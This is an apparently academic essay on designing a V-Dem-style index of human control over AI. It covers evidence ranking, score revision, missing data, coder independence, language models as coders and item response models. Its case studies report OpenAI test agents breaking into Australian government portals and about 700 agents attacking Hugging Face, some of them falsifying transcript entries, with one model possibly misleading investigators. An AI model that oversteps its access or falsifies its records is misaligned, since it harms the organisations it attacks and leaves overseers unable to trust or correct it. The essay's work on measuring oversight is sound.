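A secretive regime can't hide an election, but Coppedge and colleagues observe that it may hide the true value of the goods and services in its economy. The extent of human control over AI is often similarly easy to hide. A developer can use a model internally for months without announcing it, and outsiders may never learn what the model did or whether anyone could have stopped it. Answering even a well-written question about how long an organisation could manage without AI may require staffing and breakdown records that only the organisation has.

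Coders need rules for evidence that is late, missing, or supplied by the organisation they are rating. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show why.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and the agency noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September,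 and the prime minister announced it later that month. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery of the breach and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

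Suppose an index had asked coders how long OpenAI's staff took to notice unauthorised actions by its test agents outside the company, on a scale from 0 (more than a month) to 4 (no such actions occurred). A coder who rated June in early July would have known of no incident and might well have chosen 4, but the correct answer now appears to be 0.

Five coders would not have helped, because all five would have lacked the same fact. If they had agreed on 4, the score could have been badly wrong and still had a narrow margin of uncertainty. Confidence ratings help only if coders realise how much evidence they are missing.

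The question should therefore offer "cannot tell" as an answer, and a score of 4 should require evidence that someone looked for unauthorised actions and found none. Under this rule, coders would have answered "cannot tell" for June until September. Anthropic, another leading developer, told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is better evidence than no report, although Anthropic did the search itself and outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

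### Revising old scores

Once the breach became public, the index should have lowered OpenAI's score for June. Lowering the September score instead would suggest that control weakened that month, but September was only when the public found out. Coders should record when an incident happened, when the developer discovered it, when it told those affected, and when the public learned of it. They should score OpenAI's delay in notifying the agency under a separate question, for August and September.

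The original scores should remain available. Someone studying whether a regulator ignored warnings in July needs to know what the index showed in July, including its mistakes. OpenAI (2026) did something similar on a small scale by dating the updates to its post about the Hugging Face attack, so readers can see what the company added and when.

Coders may have to revise a score more than once. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister said that the agent's contacts with three other sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to the November timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By then OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, some of it non-public. The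 Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI's review of past tests goes back to November 2025. Coders may therefore have to revise scores for 2025 as well.

Late evidence can also create false trends. Suppose a developer has ten serious failures every year, of which five become public in the same year and five in the next. Each annual release of the index will show ten failures for the previous year and five for the latest one, so control will always seem to have just improved.

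Analysts could avoid this by comparing only the first figure published for each year, but that works only if developers keep disclosing failures at the same speed, and they may not. After the Medicare case, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, KBC reported. If the developer in the example began to disclose everything at once, its first published figure would jump from five failures to ten, and greater openness would look like a loss of control. Analysts could detect this from the recorded dates.

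Hindsight can also bias coders when they revise earlier answers. After a scandal, they may mark a company down on questions unrelated to the scandal. The index's managers should reopen only the questions that the new evidence affects, and ask coders to name the fact that changed their answer.

### What independent access added

The Medicare evidence came mostly from OpenAI and government records. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators also got access. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, an internal alert followed on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly admitted responsibility the next day. At the end of the month, Fortune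 (2026) noted that models other than the two OpenAI had mentioned might have taken part.

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, having worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation put the number of agents in the attack at about 700. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A coder who relied on the earlier accounts could have recorded the attack as an isolated malfunction.

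OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' activity. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke with nine of its researchers. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI still set many of the terms of the investigation. It chose the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. Some transcripts were incomplete, and about 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, though METR found only small-scale falsification. The investigators had too much material to analyze themselves, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models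 involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. They acknowledge that this worry influenced their drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

For an index of human control, the biggest gap in the evidence is the week after 13 July, when OpenAI failed to realise what its agents had done. The investigators did not examine the week because their period ended on 13 July and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. Most of what coders know about that week comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Forlini notes that the report omits the specific instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

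The admission that nobody noticed for a week is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. (It may be less embarrassing than admitting that someone had noticed and done nothing, so a coder should not treat it as beyond doubt.)

### Ranking the evidence

Coders could start from the following ranking of evidence, strongest first. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran on the model.

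| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | What happened inside the organisation, from records and interviews | The organisation may limit the scope |
| Regulator's finding | Facts the regulator established with legal powers | Often slow, and may concern legality more than control |
| Organisation's incident report | Dates, causes and failures known only to insiders | The organisation decides what to leave out |
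| System card | Test results for a particular model | The developer chooses the tests, and may publish nothing about internal models |
| Press report | Events the organisation did not announce | Early accounts can be wrong |
| Private testimony | Habits and pressures that no document records | Others can't check it |

Coders should depart from this order when they have good reason. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* is a press report, but it draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, so it is better evidence on the dates than an audit that did not cover them. A system card would probably not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

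How much weight a claim deserves also depends on its type. OpenAI's statement that it took about a month to notify Australia counts against the company, so coders can give it more weight than the company's statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The second statement may well be true, but what OpenAI found also depends on how carefully it looked.

Several articles may rest on a single source. For example, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report by Euronews, so a coder who has read both still has only one account. Secondary sources can also disagree on simple facts. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the European Union's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use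 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Coders should look for the original document whenever the difference could change a score.

Private testimony is at the bottom because readers can't verify it, but on some questions it may be all there is. No document is likely to record that employees are afraid to switch a system off. The index could accept such a claim if two people made it independently, and tell readers that the score rests on testimony. (Whether insiders should also act as coders is a separate question.)

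### What coders could obtain by December 2026

The strongest evidence in December 2026 came from outside evaluators that companies had voluntarily given access. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. According to METR, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access had let it draw a conclusion about risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It added that an assessment of a whole company could be repeated periodically. Such assessments would suit an annual index well, but they would not cover developers that refused to take part.

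According to The Decoder, METR wants more access for investigations of serious incidents, including the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. In August, the investigators could do only some of this.

The law had produced less evidence that coders could use. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that the EU's AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them and to report serious incidents. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the office doesn't learn enough this way, it can run its own evaluation of the model.

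Bot Mutiny reported that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, although legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to them. On 6 November the office sent further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

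In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies, so the inquiry had produced no findings for coders to use. Australia was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome, but that would not help coders score 2026 either.

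### What to do with missing answers

Some answers will still be missing after every revision. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted items, each scored from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). Coders can score a developer on six items, with a mean of 0.7, but have no usable evidence on the other four.

The six known items contribute 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 points. If the four unknown items are all 0, the overall score is 4.2 ÷ 10 = 0.42. If they are all 1, it is (4.2 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.82. The true score lies between 0.42 and 0.82, provided the six known scores are right. The gap of 0.40 equals the share of items that are missing, regardless of the scores on the known items.

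Index designers can avoid publishing such a wide range by dropping the missing items, assuming the worst about them, or filling them in with estimates (imputation). The table applies these rules to three invented developers. All three have the same six known items. Alder publishes its other four, which score 0.2 each. Birch has the same four scores but hides them. Cedar hides four items that would score 0.9 each. The imputed value is 0.5, assumed to be the average among developers that publish.

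| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Drop missing items | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Assume the worst | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Impute 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Report bounds | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.82 |

Dropping undisclosed items rewards secrecy. Birch has as much control as Alder but scores 0.20 higher because it hides its weaknesses. Any developer can raise its score by withholding evidence on an item that scores below its average.

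A student-built pilot index of countries' vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding counts an indicator towards a country's score only if the country has data for it. The index covers 27 countries and draws on 117 indicators. The students chose not to penalise gaps because data were scarce, and they acknowledge that this is connected to the index's limitations. They also set a 30% threshold for missing data and found that the ranking stayed mostly the same when they filled gaps in other ways.

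Dropping missing indicators is easier to defend in an index of countries, since a country may lack a figure because nobody collected it. But if 30% of a country's equally weighted indicators were missing, its lowest and highest possible scores would be 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. That is more than half the 57.6-point gap between the highest-scoring country, Denmark, and the lowest, China. Dropping items would be riskier in an index of AI developers, who may know which answers would hurt them and could withhold those answers.

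Assuming the worst gives developers a reason to publish, because publishing any item that scores above 0 raises their score. But it also makes secrecy look like a loss of control. Cedar has the best control of the three but ties for the lowest score. If it had published everything the year before, its score would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.42 without any change in how it supervised its systems. The rule would also penalize military units, which may be legally unable to publish.

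Imputation is reasonable when the missing items resemble the known ones, for instance if a few coders missed a deadline. It is much less reasonable when an organisation decides what to hide. In the table, imputation overrates Birch and underrates Cedar, and readers who saw only 0.62 could not tell how much of it was imputed.

An index of human control should report the bounds and score disclosure separately. Alder would get 100% for disclosure, and Birch and Cedar 60% each. Coders should also record why an answer is missing, distinguishing information the organisation refused to provide from things nobody has ever measured. A refusal lowers the organisation's disclosure score. Designers can safely drop questions that don't apply.

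Expert judgment can narrow the bounds. If credible testimony showed that each of Cedar's hidden items scored at least 0.25, the lower bound would rise from 0.42 to 0.52. Coders would need to state this evidence; otherwise, the narrower range would amount to imputation.

Bounds may be too cautious to give early warning, which is a serious drawback. If the mean of Birch's six known items fell from 0.7 to 0.2, its range would move from 0.42–0.82 to 0.12–0.52. Because the two ranges overlap, the bounds alone could not prove that overall control had declined, despite the large drop in the known items, which make up most of the evidence. The index should therefore also include the trend in items that coders could score in both years.

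## Choosing coders and keeping them independent of AI developers

When a developer withholds evidence, its employees are the most likely to know the missing answers. Recruiting them as coders could fill many of the index's gaps, but they would be rating the company that pays them. V-Dem has a similar problem with people close to governments, and its rules for choosing coders are a good starting point.

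### V-Dem's five criteria

Coppedge and colleagues look first for expertise in the subject of a survey. Coders usually have an advanced degree or relevant publications, but a respected journalist or a former high court judge can also qualify. They look next for a connection to the country, so at least three of the five coders for each survey should be citizens or permanent residents. This helps to avoid a Western or Northern bias. V-Dem relaxes this rule for a few countries where qualified, independent residents are hard to find or might be in danger. Coders must also be willing to give the questions time and careful thought, which V-Dem calls "seriousness of purpose."

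The fourth criterion, impartiality, matters most for an AI index. V-Dem disqualifies people with close past or present ties to political parties, senior government officials or politically affiliated think tanks. It also avoids anyone a powerful actor could threaten or reward. Finally, V-Dem wants a mix of professional backgrounds, although about 70% of its coders work at universities.

Such people are hard to find. V-Dem has considered over 30,000 candidates to recruit its roughly 5,000 coders, and its latest release averages 5.1 coders for each survey in each country, barely above the target of five. The hypothetical AI index described earlier would need 1,800 sets of ratings a year for its 360 decision domains. If each coder took one domain and the index recruited one in six candidates, as V-Dem has, it would need more than 10,000 candidates. Coders would have to take several domains each,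 or the index would have to start smaller.

Where impartial experts are scarce, V-Dem tries to recruit people who together represent a range of political views, so that their biases might offset one another. This works only if the biases are about equally strong. Suppose an employee of an AI company rates its oversight as 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a campaigner against the company rates it as 0. Their ratings average 2 whether the correct rating is 1 or 3. Readers could at least tell from the wide disagreement that the score is uncertain.

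### Secrecy and pay

V-Dem doesn't name its coders, and it neither confirms nor denies that a particular person took part. (Experts on the period before 1900 can choose to be acknowledged.) Taking part can be dangerous in a repressive country, and nobody can predict which countries will become repressive. Governments also have an incentive to influence the ratings, because other organisations use V-Dem's data in ways that can affect a country's status.

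People who rate AI companies are more likely to lose a job, a contract or access to a model. In October 2026, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without a good explanation. Whatever the reason, their former colleagues might now hesitate to criticise the company under their own names. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

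Anonymity would be harder to protect than it is at V-Dem, which publishes each coder's ratings without a name. An unnamed rating of Brazil's courts might have come from any of thousands of people, but perhaps only 20 know how a particular developer's shutdown procedure works. For each developer, the index could publish only the combined score and the spread of ratings, and let outside statisticians examine the individual ratings under a confidentiality agreement.

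Secrecy also prevents readers from checking coders' interests for themselves. The index could therefore report, for each score, how many coders have each type of tie to the industry, and an independent reviewer could verify a sample of the coders' declarations.

V-Dem pays coders a small fee for each survey they complete. Coppedge and colleagues don't consider this a significant threat to the quality of the ratings, since these experts could earn far more for the same work elsewhere. V-Dem has had trouble recruiting coders in both the richest and the poorest countries. An AI index would probably have the same problem, because a small fee won't tempt an engineer, while a nurse or a welfare adviser may be unable to give up a day's wages. A flat fee that covers lost earnings would let more people take part. It should depend only on finishing the work, and AI developers shouldn't pay any of it.

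### Who knows enough to rate control over AI

V-Dem can usually find coders who know a country well and are independent of its government, because most residents don't work for the government. An AI index could find similar coders for hospitals or benefits agencies. It would struggle with developers, since nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of one works for it, owns its shares or has a contract with it. If three of five coders had to come from inside the company, the score would mostly reflect staff opinion. A panel made up entirely of outsiders would depend heavily on what the company chose to publish.

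| Possible coder | What they can see | What might sway them |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff of a developer | Internal tests and incidents, and who can really stop a system | Salary, shares, loyalty, fear of dismissal |
| Former staff with equity | The same, until they left | The value of their shares, or a grievance |
| Contracted evaluators | The models and records the developer shows them | Hope of further contracts and access |
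| Academics with company funding | Research methods, and sometimes unreleased models | Grants, computing power, jobs for their students |
| Regulators | Documents they can demand by law | Credit or blame for their own supervision |
| Auditors | Records and interviews within an agreed scope | Fees from the organisation they audit |
| Sector professionals | How people use AI at work | Their employer's reputation, fear for their jobs |
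| Affected people | Notices, delays and appeals | The outcome of their own case |

Equity is a particularly strong incentive because the sums can be large. A coder with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if the price fell by 1%, far more than any likely fee for coding. A poor score might not move the price, but a coder who owns shares may still prefer to believe that the company is well run.

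Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The listing should eventually make it easier for former staff to sell their shares and remove the conflict of interest. It also lets pension funds buy shares, so an academic who has never worked in the industry may own a tiny part of a developer without knowing it. The index should therefore bar coders who hold shares directly and ignore holdings through a diversified fund. Some people will want to give their shares away. Jacob Coxon, whose departure from Anthropic NDTV reported in September 2026, has pledged to donate his equity. Donating removes the personal gain, although a donor may still want the gift to be worth a lot.

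Contracted evaluators are harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute reported that payments from developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, limited the independence of outside testing, and its survey now asks companies about their evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. But there is reason not to assume that every such tie makes an evaluator lenient. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes ratings by Gray Swan, a start-up that has developed safety benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. One of Nvidia's models did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, failing 94.3% of the time. This one bad result doesn't prove that the relationship had no influence.

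Regulators who rate the systems they supervise are partly rating themselves, so they would be better as sources of evidence than as coders. A welfare claimant affected by an AI system may know only her own appeal, but an adviser who has handled 300 appeals can see whether the agency usually corrects its mistakes. The index could therefore recruit advisers as coders and survey claimants for evidence.

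### What makes a coder reliable

*What makes experts reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2019) used V-Dem data to test which experts make good coders. It analysed ratings on six randomly chosen questions, including one on the harassment of journalists and one on women's freedom of discussion. After adjusting for coders who were habitually strict or lenient, it estimated how much random error remained in each coder's ratings. It defined reliability as the inverse of that error, so a coder with half the error has twice the reliability.

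Most personal characteristics, including gender, age and type of employer, made little difference to coders' reliability. Coders who rated more years or answered more questions were no more or less reliable. The clearest result was that coders who varied their ratings more were more reliable on all six questions, perhaps because they paid more attention to changing conditions. Confident coders were more reliable on most of the questions. Coders who considered Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic, which Marquardt and colleagues took as a sign of low general knowledge, tended to be less reliable on four of the six questions.

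Living in the country had no consistent effect on coders' reliability. This doesn't necessarily undermine V-Dem's rule that three in five coders should have a connection to the country, because the study measured reliability by agreement with other coders, and local coders may be most valuable when they disagree. If four outsiders all overrated a hospital's oversight of AI, and a nurse who had watched the reviewers at work rated it correctly, the nurse would appear unreliable by this measure.

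The study also doesn't show whether company money affects judgement. Marquardt and colleagues compared coders at public universities, private universities, government bodies and other employers, but didn't ask who funded the coders' research. An academic with a grant from an AI company would count only as a university employee. If most coders had such grants and gave slightly too generous scores, they would agree with one another and appear reliable.

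The results support recruiting coders who know the subject and are confident in their knowledge, without worrying much about their job titles. Variation in ratings will be less useful at first as a measure of coders' attention, because someone who has rated a developer for three years in which little changed has had no reason to vary their answers. The index could check attention earlier by including invented cases that plainly deserve different ratings.

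### The AI Safety Index as a precedent

The AI Safety Index already uses a panel of experts to assess AI companies. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

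Seven experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of a youth advocacy group. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and their lack of conflicts of interest. Four of the seven had also graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024).

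Each grader graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had the lowest scores and received failing grades.

An index of human control should give every grader the same file of evidence, as the institute does. V-Dem's coders mostly rely on their own knowledge, which would be a poor basis for rating companies that few outsiders know well. The institute's file also explains Chinese regulation, so that graders don't judge Chinese companies by American or European expectations alone.

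But a shared file can mislead all the graders in the same way. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. One indicator adds to this difficulty because it concerns whether a company answered the institute's own survey, so a company could improve its grade by cooperating with the index without making any system safer.

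The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the graders disagreed. An average of 2.0 could come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F. If all seven experts had graded every domain and one had rated Google DeepMind two full letters higher throughout, the company's overall score would have risen by 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29, enough to overtake OpenAI. In practice, some domains had fewer graders, so one person could have had even more influence.

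The report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+, and a margin of uncertainty would probably have included both grades.

The institute names its graders but does not publish their grades. V-Dem publishes its coders' ratings without their names, which is better for an index of human control because other researchers can measure disagreement and look for bias. If individual ratings might identify a coder, the index can publish only the spread of the ratings.

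eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. One of the graders called the domain on current harms "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Companies with poor grades could also object to the publisher. The Future of Life Institute runs campaigns about AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", so a company could dismiss the index as partisan, however careful the graders were.

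### Excluding insiders, testing for bias, or asking only for facts

Excluding everyone who has a conflict of interest would be the simplest approach. Readers would understand the rule, and developers couldn't place their own people on the panel. If the rule covered past ties as well as present ones, as V-Dem's does, it would also exclude most people who have ever worked on a frontier model. The remaining coders would rely largely on the same public documents, so they could all miss the same incident, as the Medicare case showed.

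Another option is to let insiders rate developers but publish their ties and test whether those ties affect the scores. The panel may be too small to detect an effect. With 12 frontier developers and five coders for each, the index would have 60 coders. Suppose 20 of them have industry ties, and those ties raise their ratings by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. If the standard deviation of ratings across coders is about one point, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/20 + 1/40), or about 0.27, which is almost as large as the bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, the index would need about 175 coders in each group.

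Even a clear difference in ratings would be hard to interpret. Coders with ties to AI developers may rate a company higher because they are biased, or because they have seen safeguards that work. Having all coders rate an invented company could give them the same facts. This would show whether coders with ties are generally lenient, but not whether they favour their own employer, because none of them would have ties to the invented company.

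It is better for insiders at AI developers to supply facts and for impartial coders to decide the scores. An employee could report whether anyone halted a training run in 2026, how long it took and what happened to the person who asked for the halt. Coders outside the company would then judge what this implied about human control. Insiders could also rate invented cases, which would show whether they call an arrangement "adequate" when outsiders would call it poor.

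V-Dem treats some of its own data in much this way. About 350 of its coders also rated other countries for a single date, 1 January 2012, covering an average of 5.5 countries each. V-Dem calls this lateral coding. Since the 2020 release, it has used these ratings to learn how coders use the scale, but not directly to score the countries.

If hundreds of AI developers' employees rated the same invented cases as the outside coders, their answers could indirectly shift the real scores by changing the model's estimate of how strict the outside coders are. The index should analyse the employees' ratings separately to prevent this.

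Insiders could still mislead coders by reporting only favourable facts. The index team should ask every developer's staff the same questions, including awkward ones, and look for documents or a second independent witness to confirm the answers. Some false answers will get through, but false statements about dates or events are easier to disprove later than generous opinions are, and coders can then correct the score.

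Anyone who draws a salary from an AI developer, directly holds its shares or has a current contract with it should supply only facts, not ratings. People with smaller or older ties could rate other companies if they declare those ties. The index team could still run the statistical test each year and publish the result, with a warning that a small panel will miss modest biases. The rules can be simpler for hospitals and benefits agencies. The team could exclude the managers responsible for a system and its supplier's staff, and recruit people who do the same work elsewhere.

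### Language models as coders

A language model has no salary or shares, and it can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 could do the work of V-Dem's coders. They gave the models the wording of 54 V-Dem questions and asked them to rate 171 countries for 2023. V-Dem published its 2023 ratings after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have copied them.

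The average correlation with V-Dem's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama. On average, GPT-4o rated countries 0.28 points lower than the human coders did, and it was too pessimistic about roughly 80% of them. Llama rated them 0.5 points higher and was too optimistic about 97%. These comparisons treat the human ratings as the standard, though human coders may share a bias. Both models came close to the human ratings for countries on which the coders agreed, such as Denmark. They did worst where the coders disagreed, mostly in poorer and less democratic countries. This is a serious weakness for an index of human control, which would most need help with its difficult cases.

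Newer models match V-Dem more closely. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test on 53 of the questions with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. It did better than GPT-4o, Llama and two current models, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. However, V-Dem's ratings for 2023 had been public for more than two years by then, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Models could do a good deal worse on an index of human control, which would have no past ratings for them to have learned in training.

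Models do fairly well when they have a text to read. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had GPT-6 Luna judge whether tweets were relevant to content moderation, it agreed with trained annotators on 91% of one sample and 84% of another. Deciding whether a hospital could cope without AI takes more judgement, but a model might reliably find the passage in a report that says how many staff the hospital has.

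A model's confidence also needs checking. When GPT-6 Luna judged which of two political parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 16% of Qwen's. If the index gave more weight to confident coders, an overconfident model could have too much influence.

Using models as coders is cheap. In the V-Dem test, the newer models cost between one and six US cents per 1,000 answers. At those prices, a model could answer 50 questions about each of 360 decision domains for about a dollar, although giving it long documents to read would cost more. People running an index on a tight budget might therefore be tempted to drop their human coders.

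The index should resist using AI models as coders, because the models would be rating the companies that made them. A developer could train its model to rate the company generously, either deliberately or by accident through its choice of training data. The index's designers could test for this by giving a model the same invented case several times, changing only the name of the developer. If the rating rises when the model's own maker is named, the model is biased.

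Combining several models would help with some biases. When Weidmann and colleagues averaged the ratings from GPT-4o and Llama, the average difference from the human ratings fell to about 0.1 points, because one model's ratings were too pessimistic and the other's too optimistic. But they warn that researchers can't know in advance which way a model's ratings will lean. Models from rival developers might also share a bias in favour of AI in general, which averaging wouldn't remove.

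If a developer replaced its model between two annual surveys, scores could also change even though nothing had changed in the hospitals or companies being rated. Using the same downloadable model every year would prevent this, but its knowledge would gradually become outdated, and it would need documents about recent events.

Relying on AI to find out whether people rely too much on AI could also be self-defeating. METR's investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them about an attack it took part in. An index scored entirely by models would face the same risk in every domain and might fail just when human control was weakest.

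Models could safely do the more limited job of gathering evidence for human coders. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that V-Dem's coders don't record the facts behind their scores. They propose that models supply background information with references, which the coders can then verify. In an index of human control, a model could similarly gather staffing figures, incident reports and appeal results, and human coders would check the sources and choose the ratings.

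The model still has some influence because it selects the facts that coders see. For a random tenth of the domains, researchers could compile the evidence without AI and give it to a separate group of coders. If those coders gave noticeably different scores, the researchers would know that the model was leaving out something important.

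## Turning several coders' ratings into one estimate

The obvious way to combine five coders' ratings of a decision domain into one score is to average them, as most expert surveys in political science do. V-Dem instead uses a statistical model, mainly because coders place the boundaries between answer categories at different points, which is called differential item functioning.

### Where a plain average goes wrong

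Suppose five coders rate a hospital's oversight of its AI system from 0 to 4. Four answer 3 and the fifth, who is stricter, answers 1, so the average is 2.6. The next year the strict coder drops out, the other four answer 3 again, and the average rises to 3.0 even though nothing at the hospital has changed.

Comparisons between units have the same problem. If strict coders rate the hospital and lenient ones rate a benefits agency, the hospital may score lower even if its staff have more control. Agreement between coders doesn't rule this out. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues point out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (2026) that five coders may all say a government "mostly" respects people's freedom from political killings and still disagree about how much it respects that freedom.

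Some coders are also more careful than others. An average gives someone who finished the survey in ten minutes the same weight as someone who spent a day reading incident reports. This adds noise, which can hide even large differences. When Pemstein and colleagues averaged the ratings of political killings in the Netherlands since 1900, the 95% intervals for the Nazi occupation overlapped substantially with those for peacetime, but their model put the occupation clearly below every other period.

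### The model

V-Dem uses an ordinal item response model, a type of model that came out of educational testing. It assumes that each case has a true position on a continuous scale. A coder perceives this position with some error, then reports the category it seems to fall in. The chance that coder r gives category k is

Φ(τ_rk − β_r z) − Φ(τ_r,k−1 − β_r z)

- z is the case's true position, the latent trait. For this index, a higher z means more human control.
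- β_r is coder r's reliability. The larger it is, the more closely the coder's answers follow z. At zero, they are pure noise.
- τ_rk is the threshold at the top of category k for coder r, and τ_r,k−1 is the threshold at the bottom. The lowest category has no bottom (−∞) and the highest has no top (+∞).
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5.

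For example, two coders, Dora and Emil, rate a case with z = 0.4 on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. Both have β = 1. Dora's thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. Emil is stricter, with thresholds of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The chance that Dora answers 2 is Φ(1 − 0.4) − Φ(0 − 0.4), which is 0.726 − 0.345, or about 38%. The other chances are calculated the same way.

| Answer | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 18% |
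| 1 | 26% | 36% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |

Dora most often answers 2 and Emil most often answers 1. Over many such cases, her ratings would average 1.85 and his 1.41, although the cases are equally good. Given their thresholds, the model can treat her 2 and his 1 as nearly the same evidence about z.

A coder's β determines how sharply their ratings separate well-controlled cases from badly controlled ones. A coder with β = 1 and a middle threshold of 0 gives a well-controlled case (z = 1) a 2 or a 3 about 84% of the time, and a badly controlled case (z = −1) only 16% of the time. For a coder with β = 0.25, the figures are 60% and 40%. The second coder's ratings contain only a little information, so the model gives them less weight.

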